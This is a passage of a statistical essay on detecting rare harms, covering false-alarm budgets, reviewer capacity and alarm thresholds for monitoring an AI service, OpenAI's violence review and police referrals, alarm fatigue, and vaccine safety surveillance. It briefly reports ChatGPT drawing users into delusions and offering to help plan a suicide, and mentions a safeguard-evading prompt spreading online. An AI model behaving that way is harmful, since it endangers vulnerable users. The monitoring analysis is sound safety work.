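The same study missed an important problem, acute myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Pfizer boosters. Of the 20 cases that followed 2.47 million boosters, 8 fell on days 3 and 4. In a test of only that diagnosis and those two days, chosen in advance, the probability of so many cases by chance would have been about one in four million. After adjustment for everything else in the search, the p-value was 0.0163, which wasn't significant. A separate program that monitored a short list of outcomes chosen in advance did produce a signal for myocarditis and a related condition after boosters.

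Yih and colleagues also ran separate searches by age. After the Moderna booster, clusters of chest pain and enlarged lymph nodes appeared only among people aged 18 to 39. But TreeScan adjusts for multiple comparisons only within each search, not across searches. The study ran about 17 searches across vaccine combinations and age groups, so the chance of at least one false cluster was roughly 16% if the searches were independent and there were no real effects. One cluster, of viral pneumonia in people over 65 who had received two Janssen doses, had a p-value of 0.0082. The researchers thought it might be due to chance and saw no plausible way for the vaccine to cause it, so they didn't investigate further.

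### When one cause sets off many alarms

In *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023), a search of more than 60,000 possible adverse events found clusters of influenza, cough and COVID-19 several weeks after a Pfizer booster. The likely cause of all three was the winter spread of respiratory viruses. A stricter correction for multiple testing wouldn't have prevented these false alarms, because the clusters were real and the only error was suspecting the vaccine.

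On an AI service, one faulty update could raise 30 alarms across related categories and groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a 10% target for the expected share of false alarms, might also let through three unrelated false alarms. Then 9% of the 33 alarms would be false, but an engineer who grouped them by cause would find one real incident and three false ones.

Shared causes can also produce many false alarms at once. Suppose a change in the judge sets off 1,000 false alarms on one day in 100, and there are no false alarms on the other days. The average daily false discovery rate is 1%, but the bad day could overwhelm the reviewers. For strongly correlated tests, Robertson and colleagues suggest limiting the chance that the share of alarms that are false ever exceeds a chosen level, instead of limiting the average share.

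### Categories invented after seeing the data

Suppose a reviewer notices eight conversations in which the assistant gave the wrong train times, and creates a new category for them. Testing that category on the same day's traffic would be misleading, because the reviewer created it only after noticing an unusual number of cases. Bonferroni's rule can't correct for this unless someone can count all the other patterns the reviewer would have noticed. TreeScan's threshold doesn't account for it either, because its simulations include only categories already in the tree.

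The service can instead keep the definition fixed and test it on later traffic, counting this as a new test in the running budget. It can also estimate a baseline by applying the definition to old logs, excluding the conversations that led to it.

E-values allow more freedom in choosing among tests that were already running. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the false discovery guarantee holds for any set of alarms a reviewer chooses, as long as every e-value in the set is large enough for a set of that size. P-values have no equivalent guarantee. With e-values, a reviewer on the imaginary service could look at 20 alarms and keep only the five most worrying, if each of those five had reached \$20,000.

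### Should every alarm count equally?

The false discovery rate gives an alarm about clumsy jokes the same weight as one about help with a biological weapon, and it doesn't count missed changes. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) adds a limit on misses, measured as the share of streams declared normal that have changed. This limit also gives every miss the same weight, regardless of severity, and it doesn't help much when changes are rare. If 20 of 10,000 streams have changed and the monitor misses all of them, the share is only 0.2%.

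One approach is to use the two kinds of weights in the online methods that Robertson and colleagues describe. Penalty weights make alarms about important categories count for more in the false discovery rate, and prior weights make alarms easier to raise where a real change is more likely. Penalty weights don't account for missed failures, so a service worried about missing a catastrophic failure also has to give that category a larger share of the budget.

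Bonferroni's rule makes it easy to give some tests a larger share of the false-alarm budget. Suppose ten of the 200 categories are catastrophic, making up 500 of the 10,000 tests. If the service gives them half of its 10% budget, each of those tests gets a threshold of 0.0001, ten times as lenient as under an equal split. The other 9,500 tests get about 0.000005 each, roughly half of what an equal split would give them, which seems a good tradeoff.

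The myocarditis result is a strong argument for separate false-alarm budgets, since the short list of outcomes produced a signal that the broad search missed. An AI service could monitor its known catastrophic failures separately and search everything else with a stricter threshold. Two lists with a 10% false discovery rate each could have a combined rate of up to 20%, so the size of each budget should depend partly on how many alarms reviewers can investigate. A catastrophic failure missing from the short list would still have to meet the stricter threshold.

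## Where should the alarm threshold be set when reviewers are few?

Every flag and rate alarm takes someone's time. With unlimited staff, a service could choose its thresholds by weighing the effort of checking a conversation against the harm of missing a failure. Most services have far too few reviewers for that, so their thresholds depend mainly on how much those reviewers can read.

### The cost rule

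Let $p$ be the chance that a conversation contains a failure, $c$ the cost of a needless review and $m$ the cost of a miss. A review is needless only if the conversation is harmless, so the expected waste from reviewing is $(1-p)c$. The expected loss from not reviewing is $pm$. Reviewing is the better choice when $pm>(1-p)c$, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{c}{c+m}$$

Suppose a reviewer on the imaginary service costs \$200 a day and reads 100 conversations, so a needless review costs \$2. If a missed failure does \$10,000 of damage, the threshold is 0.02%. The earlier detector's precision, 0.094%, is well above that. Reading all of its million daily flags would cost about \$2 million and prevent \$9.4 million of damage.

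The same rule gives a different threshold for each possible response to a flag. The costs in this table are invented, and each response is assumed to prevent the whole \$10,000 loss.

| Response | Cost if needless | Worth doing when the chance of a failure exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| A second model reads the conversation | \$0.01 | 0.0001% |
| A person reads the conversation | \$2 | 0.02% |
| The service pauses the account for a day | \$50 | 0.5% |

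The rule requires the actual probability that an item is a failure. A score from a classifier trained on data that was half failures overstates that probability, because failures are much rarer in live traffic.

Setting the threshold this way also requires people to agree on the costs. If one person puts the cost of a miss at \$1,000 and another at \$1 million, their thresholds are 0.2% and 0.0002%. The losses also fall on different people. The company pays the reviewers, a missed failure may hurt someone who has never used the service, and a needless review exposes a harmless user's conversation to a stranger. If that loss of privacy counts as \$10, $c$ rises from \$2 to \$12, the threshold rises to 0.12%, and the detector's average flag is no longer worth reading. Slow reviews also raise the threshold. If reviewers can prevent only a tenth of the damage because they usually arrive too late,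 the threshold rises to 0.2%, even with $c$ at \$2.

### Two hundred reviewers

Suppose the imaginary service has 200 reviewers who each read 100 conversations a day. Together they can read 20,000 conversations, or 0.02% of traffic, but the detector flags 50 times that many. If they picked flags at random, they would find about 19 of the day's 1,000 failures. Under the cost rule, the other 980,000 flags are worth reading too. That would justify hiring enough people to have 10,000 reviewers, but the 200 reviewers can't use the rule to choose which flags to read today.

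When reviewers are few, they do best by sorting the flags by expected benefit and reading from the top until they run out of time. The threshold is the expected benefit of the last flag they read. Costs still matter when deciding whether to hire another reviewer, who would cost \$200 a day and read the next 100 conversations on the list. Hiring pays off if more than 0.02% of those conversations contain failures.

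If reviewers can read 20,000 conversations a day, a fixed threshold that produces 20,000 flags on an average day will cause backlogs. If a news story raises the number of flags by 10% for ten days, 20,000 conversations are still waiting at the end. A daily quota avoids the backlog but makes the threshold stricter on busy days, so reviewers might read a conversation on a quiet Sunday that they would have skipped on a busy Monday. With a quota, the service also can't use the number of reviews to estimate its failure rate, because that number is always 20,000.

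Rate alarms also take up engineers' limited time. The 10,000 monitors in the last section produce ten false alarms a day. If each one takes an engineer half a day to rule out, that is full-time work for five engineers. Making false alarms ten times rarer would free nine-tenths of that time, and in the earlier CUSUM example it added only about two days to the detection delay.

### Two stages of screening

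Suppose the service puts two automatic stages before its reviewers, and each passes on 1% of harmless conversations. The first stage reduces 100 million conversations to about a million, and the second to about 10,000. If each stage has a sensitivity of 94%, about 880 real failures also get through, and the reviewers can read everything that gets through in little more than half a day.

This would work badly if the second stage repeated the first stage's mistakes. The reviewers have time to check about 19,000 false flags, so the second stage can pass on at most 1.9% of the conversations that the first wrongly flagged. If it passes on 10%, about 100,000 false flags reach the reviewers, who then have time for only a fifth of the queue and find about 175 failures instead of 880. The service has to test the second stage on the first stage's false flags. Tests on ordinary harmless conversations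 wouldn't reveal the problem, since the second stage might still pass on only 1% of those.

Real failures that both detectors miss are harder to notice. If an alarm requires both detectors to flag, two detectors that miss the same 6% of failures will catch 94%, compared with 88% if their misses were unrelated. But the missed failures are then all of a kind that neither model recognizes, perhaps because they are in a language both models handle poorly, so using one model to check what the other left unflagged won't find them.

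The second stage can also save reviewers time on each conversation. The output of the judges that OpenAI uses to find misaligned behavior includes an explanation of what went wrong and quotes the evidence, so a reviewer can go straight to the relevant passage. However, a hurried reviewer may accept the explanation without checking it.

### Severity and duplicates

A reviewer who reads the likeliest failures first may spend the day on trivial ones. Multiplying the chance of a failure by the cost of missing it gives a better order. These figures are invented:

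| Suspected failure | Chance that it is real | Cost of a miss | Expected loss if nobody reads it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code that might delete a file | 60% | \$500 | \$300 |
| Dangerous drug dose | 5% | \$100,000 | \$5,000 |
| Help with a biological weapon | 0.01% | \$1 billion | \$100,000 |

The weakness is in the last row, where the billion dollars is a guess. If the true figure is 100 times smaller, the weapon case ranks below the drug dose. It seems safer to reserve part of each day's reviews for catastrophic categories, much as they had their own false-alarm budget in the last section, and to rank conversations only within each part.

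Reviewers can also save capacity by grouping near-identical conversations. Suppose a prompt that gets around the assistant's safeguards spreads online, and 5,000 of the day's 20,000 conversations use it. A reviewer who reads 50 of them and applies the same decision to the rest frees almost a quarter of the day's capacity. But even if all 50 are harmless, the other 4,950 could plausibly contain up to about 290 failures.

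Grouping also prevents double counting. OpenAI notes in its child safety reporting for early 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, so the number of reports isn't a count of offenders.

### Reading conversations that nobody flagged

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations never see the failures the detector misses. Using 1,000 of the service's 20,000 daily reviews to check a random sample of unflagged conversations would rarely catch a failure that affects one conversation in 100,000. The detector misses 60 such failures a day among 99 million unflagged conversations, so the sample would include one about every four and a half years.

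Random reading is much better at finding common problems that nobody thought to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions and offering to help plan a suicide. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

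OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking. If the share was similar during that period, someone reading 1,000 random messages a day would have found about one such message every two days. A few weeks of this would have given the investigators a reason to search for more, although a distressed user isn't proof of a bad response.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals and control rooms

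Hospital researchers have studied the alarm fatigue that worried Axelsson, in which people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Experts checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 89% were false.

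A count of false alarms doesn't show whether nurses respond worse, so *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used 210 hours of video recordings to measure how quickly 36 nurses responded. In intensive care, 87% of the clinical alarms required no action, and on the ordinary ward 99% required none. Nurses took longer to respond when the same patient had set off more of these needless alarms in the previous two hours.

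The study was observational, and nurses may have been busier at those times. A slower response can also be sensible. In a later study, Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed the care of 100 children. The typical response took about ten minutes, but nurses responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in about one minute. They also responded faster if one of the child's earlier alarms had required treatment. They seem to have been estimating how likely each alarm was to matter, which is reasonable unless a real emergency looks like the usual false alarm.

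People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. This result may not carry over to reviewing conversations, but a service can check by mixing known failures into the review queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

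Refineries and chemical plants have numerical guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. *Alarm Systems*, a guide from the British industry body EEMUA, rates an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, one per five minutes as manageable, and more than one per minute as very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should get fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators got 275 alarms.

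These limits come from engineering judgment and surveys of plants, not from experiments that varied the alarm rate. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations in eight hours gets one about every five minutes, which is within the manageable range. The comparison is loose because plant operators must also run the plant, while reviewers must judge whether a stranger is dangerous. The guide's advice on priorities may carry over better. It recommends giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority, because a label that covers half the queue doesn't help people choose which alarms to handle first.

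### How OpenAI reviews threats of violence

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a staged process with a threshold at each step. Automatic tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and systems that recognize known files, first search for possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the account. A "limited subset" of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to others. Users can appeal enforcement decisions.

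In 2025, OpenAI said that "a small team" reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. It doesn't say how many conversations reach each stage. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

At three billion messages a day, the 0.05% that show signs of suicidal thinking come to 1.5 million. Even if each reviewer read 1,000 messages a day, reading them all would take 1,500 reviewers. A team that already has more true cases than it can read would need more reviewers, or an automatic response that doesn't wait for review, rather than a better detector.

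### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, eight people died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to the suspect in June 2025 for violating its policies. According to *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police*, the company had concluded that the case didn't meet its threshold for reporting to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting police.

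The failure with delusional users happened when nobody was searching for the problem, but OpenAI had found the Tumbler Ridge account months before the attack and judged it serious enough to ban. The newsletter *OpenAI Staff Urged Police Referral Months Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Davis, 2026) reports that employees wanted to tell the police but leadership held back. If so, the company's own staff disagreed about where the threshold should be. Either way, a more sensitive detector would have made no difference, because the decision that mattered came after detection.

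It is harder to tell whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. The cost rule applies to referrals too, with $c$ as the harm of sending police to someone who wasn't going to attack anyone. A person who thinks a needless referral is a thousandth as bad as a missed mass shooting should want a referral whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.1%. At that threshold, as many as 999 referrals in 1,000 could be needless. Someone who thinks a needless referral is a hundredth as bad would set the threshold at about 1%.

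Judging OpenAI's choice would also require knowing how many other banned accounts looked equally alarming and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone, but the company hasn't published either number. It is unknown whether a report would have led police to prevent the attack.

OpenAI's criteria, as described in April 2026, allow the company to contact police in uncertain cases, even when a user hasn't mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack.

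### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on October 30, 2026, reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, a little over two a day, or about one for every six million weekly users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company didn't disclose totals for earlier quarters, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

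Without those figures, the number of referrals doesn't show whether the threshold is too high or too low, how many referrals were justified, or how many dangerous users the company missed. A rise next quarter could come from more threats, a better detector, more reviewers or a lower threshold.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child safety reports in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter as the police referrals. US law requires companies to report child abuse material that they find, and software can recognize a known image far more reliably than it can predict an attack, so the gap doesn't measure OpenAI's caution about violence.

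Governments also made 28 emergency requests for user data in those six months. OpenAI's 2026 policy on such requests allows it to disclose data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI therefore seems to contact police about dangerous users much more often than police contact OpenAI in an emergency.

### The case against lower thresholds

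OpenAI supported its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots with links to two news stories. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. As Rijo recounts, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. (Those dates put the arrest in June, so this referral can't be one of the third quarter's 200.)

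The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail for almost two months. A lower threshold would produce more cases of both kinds, and the evidence in the added cases would be weaker on average. Sending the whole conversation would at least let investigators judge whether the user was planning something, writing fiction or following the chatbot's lead.

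Too many reports can also overwhelm the people who receive them. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) studied the American system for reporting online child abuse. Officers told them they had more reports than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which were urgent. A company that refers every doubtful case it lacks the capacity to review leaves the sorting to the police, who know less about the conversation than the company does.

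Lower thresholds also mean that strangers read more private conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, which can include sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. That program isn't safety review, but users may not care much why a stranger reads their conversations. People who expect their conversations to be read may also stop confiding in the assistant, including some who would otherwise have seen its advice to call a crisis line. OpenAI said in 2025 that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

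These objections are strongest against police referrals and weakest against responses that involve no other person. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Ending a chat by mistake does little harm and takes no reviewer's time, so a low threshold is easier to defend. But repeated mistakes would fall on the same people, such as crime novelists, whose accounts could be paused. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no count of chats ended or accounts paused. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027, but Rijo found no commitment to include these counts.

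## How do vaccine and drug safety systems detect rare harms?

Drug regulators have searched for rare harms in large populations for decades. If a reaction affects one person in 10,000, a trial that vaccinates 10,000 people has about a 37% chance of including no cases, so some reactions are discovered only after millions of people have had the vaccine. In the meantime, regulators look for signals, which in medical surveillance are statistical excesses that call for investigation but don't by themselves prove harm.

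The United States has two main systems for monitoring vaccine safety. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from anyone, including doctors, manufacturers and patients, even if they aren't sure the vaccine was responsible. The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) uses the medical records of about 10 million people a year, or roughly 3% of the population, according to *Meningococcal Vaccination* (2020). VAERS covers the whole country and can pick up reactions nobody expected, while the VSD's records include people who had the vaccine and stayed well.

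### Comparing reports with other reports

VAERS can't give the rate of a reaction. Many people who have a reaction never report it, and people who don't have one have nothing to report. Analysts therefore compare the mix of reports for one product with the mix for all the others, which is called disproportionality analysis. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried on Britain's database of suspected drug reactions. The figures in this table are invented:

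| | Bowel obstruction | Other reactions | Total reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New vaccine | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| All other vaccines | 40 | 19,960 | 20,000 |

Bowel obstruction makes up 2% of the reports for the new vaccine and 0.2% of the reports for the others:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{10/500}{40/20{,}000}=10$$

This doesn't mean that the vaccine makes obstruction ten times as likely. If a news story prompted people to report another 1,500 sore arms after the new vaccine, the ratio would fall to 2.5 without any change in the number of obstructions. A news story about obstruction could also raise the ratio.

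The British database produced 481 signals in three years. Evans and colleagues found that 70% were already known reactions and 13% were probably due to the disease being treated. The other 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. Detecting known reactions was a good sign that the method worked, but it gave regulators nothing new to act on.

The ratio of observed to expected reports is unreliable when a drug-reaction pair has few reports, and a large database has a huge number of such pairs. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) points out that 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions make 225 million possible pairs. If analysts expect 0.01 reports of a pair and receive one, the ratio is 100, but a single report is very weak evidence.

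Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling ratios toward 1, and it pulls hardest when counts are small. A simple version, which *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* uses, adds half a report to both counts:

$$\log_2\frac{\text{observed}+0.5}{\text{expected}+0.5}$$

The expected count is the number of reports a product-reaction pair would have if the two were unrelated. In the invented example, the new vaccine accounts for 500 of 20,500 reports, so its expected count is about 1.2 of the 50 obstruction reports. The last column of this table omits the logarithm so the ratios are easier to compare.

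| Observed | Expected | Ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 67 |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the World Health Organization's monitoring center in Uppsala have used more elaborate Bayesian versions. Suling and Pigeot warn that shrinkage can also hide a real signal when reports are still few.

Requiring several measures to agree is another way to cut false signals. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, which covers 21 years of VAERS data on a rare nerve disorder, counts a signal only if four measures all detect it. This helps with statistical flukes but can't help much with biased reporting, since all four measures use the same reports.

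### RotaShield

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants, received its US license in August 1998. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants in the control group had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the label mentioned the condition, and government advisers asked for monitoring.

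By July 7, 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares these reports with the number expected by chance. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals admitted about 51 per 100,000 infants for the condition each year. From that rate and an estimated 1.5 million doses, CDC expected 14 to 16 cases to begin within a week of a dose by chance alone, while VAERS had reports of 11 such cases.

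There was no excess by that measure, but VAERS receives reports of only some cases, and other features of the reports were suspicious. Most of the cases had begun within a week of a dose. There had also been only four reports of intussusception after all other vaccines combined in the previous eight years (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*).

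CDC then used data from which it could calculate rates. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years (one infant observed for a year is one infant-year), compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. Minnesota's rate in the week after a dose was similar, at 292, but Kaiser's rate was based on one case and Minnesota's on three. After adjustment for age, Kaiser's figures gave a relative risk of 5.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 50.

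On July 16, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine anyway. Waiting carried unusually little risk because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and CDC expected better data before then.

Better data confirmed the problem. A study in 19 states compared 429 infants who had developed intussusception with 1,763 matched controls and found that intussusception was 37 times as likely three to seven days after the first dose as in unvaccinated infants. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 12.6 to 110, but well above 1. A second study followed 463,277 children and found it was 30 times as likely. Together, the studies estimated one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield, and in October the government's advisers withdrew their recommendation.

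By the end of the year, VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August. Publicity probably prompted people to report older cases, so the surge in reports did not reliably show when the harm occurred.

### Rapid cycle analysis

RotaShield and the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) were the two cases that led US agencies to want faster monitoring. Rofecoxib left the market in 2004. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) recounts that some researchers argue its heart risks were visible up to four years earlier. Heart attacks are common without any drug, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller and report the case.

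The VSD had existed since 1990 as a partnership between CDC and several health care organizations, but it mostly did long research projects. In 2005 it formally added rapid cycle analysis, which works like this:

1. Before monitoring a vaccine, researchers choose a short list of possible harms and a risk window for each, such as the 28 days after a dose.
2. Every week, each health care organization counts the people who have had the vaccine and those who then developed each condition, by age and sex. It sends only these few numbers, and the identifiable records stay behind its firewall.
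3. Researchers calculate how many cases they would expect if the vaccine had no effect, using past rates or a comparison group.
4. They compare the observed and expected numbers with a test that allows for repeated checks.
5. If the result crosses a threshold, they investigate the signal. Otherwise they continue until the monitoring reaches a limit set in advance.

For the third step, suppose a condition affects 10 people in 100,000 each year. After 652,000 doses, the 28-day windows add up to about 50,000 person-years, so researchers would expect five cases.

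Davis stresses the importance of keeping the weekly data small. Researchers who see a signal want to break it down by variables such as ethnicity and other illnesses, but adding them all to the routine extracts would have made the extracts slow and expensive.

*Active surveillance of vaccine safety* (2005) tested the method on old records, where it detected the RotaShield problem after 2,589 doses. The first reports had reached VAERS, the older system, at about that point, so the method wouldn't have found this problem much sooner. But it would have given CDC a comparison with unvaccinated infants right away.

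### The maximized sequential test

The VSD began with Wald's test, which compares the baseline with one higher rate chosen in advance. For one childhood vaccine, the researchers got contradictory answers depending on whether they tested for a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. Suppose they expect 100 cases and observe 120. The data favor a 20% increase over no increase by about 6.5 to 1. But a researcher who tests only for a doubling would conclude that the vaccine is safe, because the data favor no increase over a doubling by about 20 million to 1.

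The statistician Martin Kulldorff, who also developed TreeScan, solved this by letting the data choose the higher rate. For $O$ observed cases and $E$ expected ones, the Poisson likelihood ratio for a relative risk $r$ is

$$e^{(1-r)E}\,r^{O}$$

It is largest when $r=O/E$. Putting that value in and taking the logarithm gives the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT:

$$(E-O)+O\ln\frac{O}{E}$$

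The statistic is zero if there are no more cases than expected. For 12 cases when 5 were expected, it is $12\ln 2.4 - 7$, or about 3.5.

The maxSPRT chooses the rate after seeing the data, like a bettor who picks the bet after learning the result. The game isn't fair, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply, and the maxSPRT needs a threshold that depends on how long the monitoring will last. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, an ordinary e-process would need a log wealth of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, however long it ran.

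Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, measure the length of surveillance by $E$, the number of cases expected so far if the vaccine is harmless. Between cases, $E$ grows and the statistic falls, so a signal can only come when a new case occurs. For each number of cases, the statistic reaches the threshold only if $E$ is no larger than a certain value. A computer works through the cases in order, adds up the chance of a false signal at each, and adjusts the threshold until the total is 5%.

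The threshold is 3.47 if monitoring can continue until 10 expected cases, 3.63 for 20, and 4.32 for 1,000. Twelve cases against 5 expected would be a signal with the limit of 10 but not with the limit of 20, because the higher limit spreads the same 5% chance of a false alarm over a longer monitoring period. In a single test, the chance of 12 or more cases when 5 are expected is only about 0.5%.

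With a threshold of 3.47, one case is enough for a signal if it occurs while the expected number of cases is below about 0.012. Kulldorff and Silva calculated the effect of requiring more cases for a signal. This table shows their results for a vaccine that doubles the risk, with a limit of 20 expected cases.

| Minimum cases for a signal | Threshold | Chance of detecting the doubling | Average expected cases before a signal |
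|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.63 | 92.1% | 6.96 |
| 3 | 3.29 | 93.6% | 6.62 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 94.8% | 6.57 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 95.7% | 6.96 |

Ruling out very early signals leaves more of the 5% false-alarm allowance for later ones, so their threshold can be lower. Requiring six cases before a signal makes detection more likely and slightly faster than requiring one. Larger risks are detected sooner with a lower minimum, so Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring three to six.

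### When past data change

Researchers can also decide in advance how much of the 5% each look may use, which is called alpha spending, or error spending. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example with two looks, each using half of the 5%. The example compares cases in the 28 days after vaccination with cases in the following 56 days in the same people. If the vaccine has no effect, about a third of the cases should fall in the first period.

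Suppose there are four cases at the first look. The chance that all four fall in the risk window is $(1/3)^4$, or 1.2%, which is within the 2.5% allowed. The chance that at least three do is 11.1%, so a signal requires all four. If three more cases arrive before the second look, a signal requires at least five of the seven in the risk window. The chance of a false signal at either look is then 4.9%, within the 5% allowed overall.

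Suppose all four early cases are in the risk window and the researchers announce a signal, but a later update to the records moves one case to the control period. The signal now rests on three of the four cases, which would happen by chance 11.1% of the time. Health records often change like this because a doctor revises a diagnosis or an audit removes one. Silva and Maro say that researchers have dealt with the problem by freezing the old data, even when they turn out to be wrong, or by restarting the error budget as if none of it had been used. Neither method has a sound statistical justification.

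Their own method asks researchers to state in advance how many counting errors they expect, then raises the thresholds enough to absorb that many. They tested it in simulations of Poisson counts with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%:

| False cases later removed | False-alarm rate, no allowance | False-alarm rate, matching allowance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 4.7% |

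The allowance slows detection. If researchers allow for three errors and none occur, a real doubling of risk takes about 46% longer to detect. In an example with real data on a known harm, 16 of the first 20 cases were in the treated group, just enough to raise a signal without an allowance. Allowing for one error raised the threshold to 17, so the first analysis didn't detect the harm. Silva and Maro expect a later analysis would have detected it. They suggest choosing the allowance by extracting the same test data repeatedly and measuring how much the counts change.

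### Nine false signals out of ten

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) gives a full tally of the Vaccine Safety Datalink's early results. The system monitored five vaccines for three years, checking for five to seven possible harms from each. Ten signals appeared, and nine turned out to be false.

Chance explains only a small part of this. Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 tests, and if each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect one or two false alarms. The sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the data, but it relies on the expected number of cases being correct. Most of the causes that Yih and colleagues list make that number wrong or the comparison unfair: poorly estimated background rates, changes in how common a disease is or how doctors code it, confounding, unsuitable comparison groups, and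 miscoded diagnoses.

As with the CUSUM, a wrong baseline can cause false alarms. If the true expected number in the earlier example is 10 instead of 5, the statistic for 12 cases falls from 3.5 to 0.2.

Changes in record-keeping misled the VSD's researchers during their first trial run. They compared the old whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough with the newer acellular one, which earlier studies had suggested was gentler. Davis reports that the old vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures. The health plans had been getting better at collecting data, which probably increased the number of recorded seizures during the same years that children were switching to the new vaccine. Once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the new vaccine had the lower risk.

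Confounding is a particular problem early on, because the first people to get a vaccine often have a higher risk of illness than those who get it later. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer employees, mentions that early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the increase didn't last as monitoring continued.

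Reporting delays usually make a vaccine look safer than it is, because some diagnoses are missing from the count. The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) has sometimes waited 12 weeks for records to fill in. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers who couldn't wait that long instead reduced the number of diagnoses they expected to see. For example, if hospitals had submitted only 60% of last month's diagnoses, they would multiply the expected number by 0.6. This works only if the delays follow their usual pattern.

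### Two studies of COVID-19 vaccines

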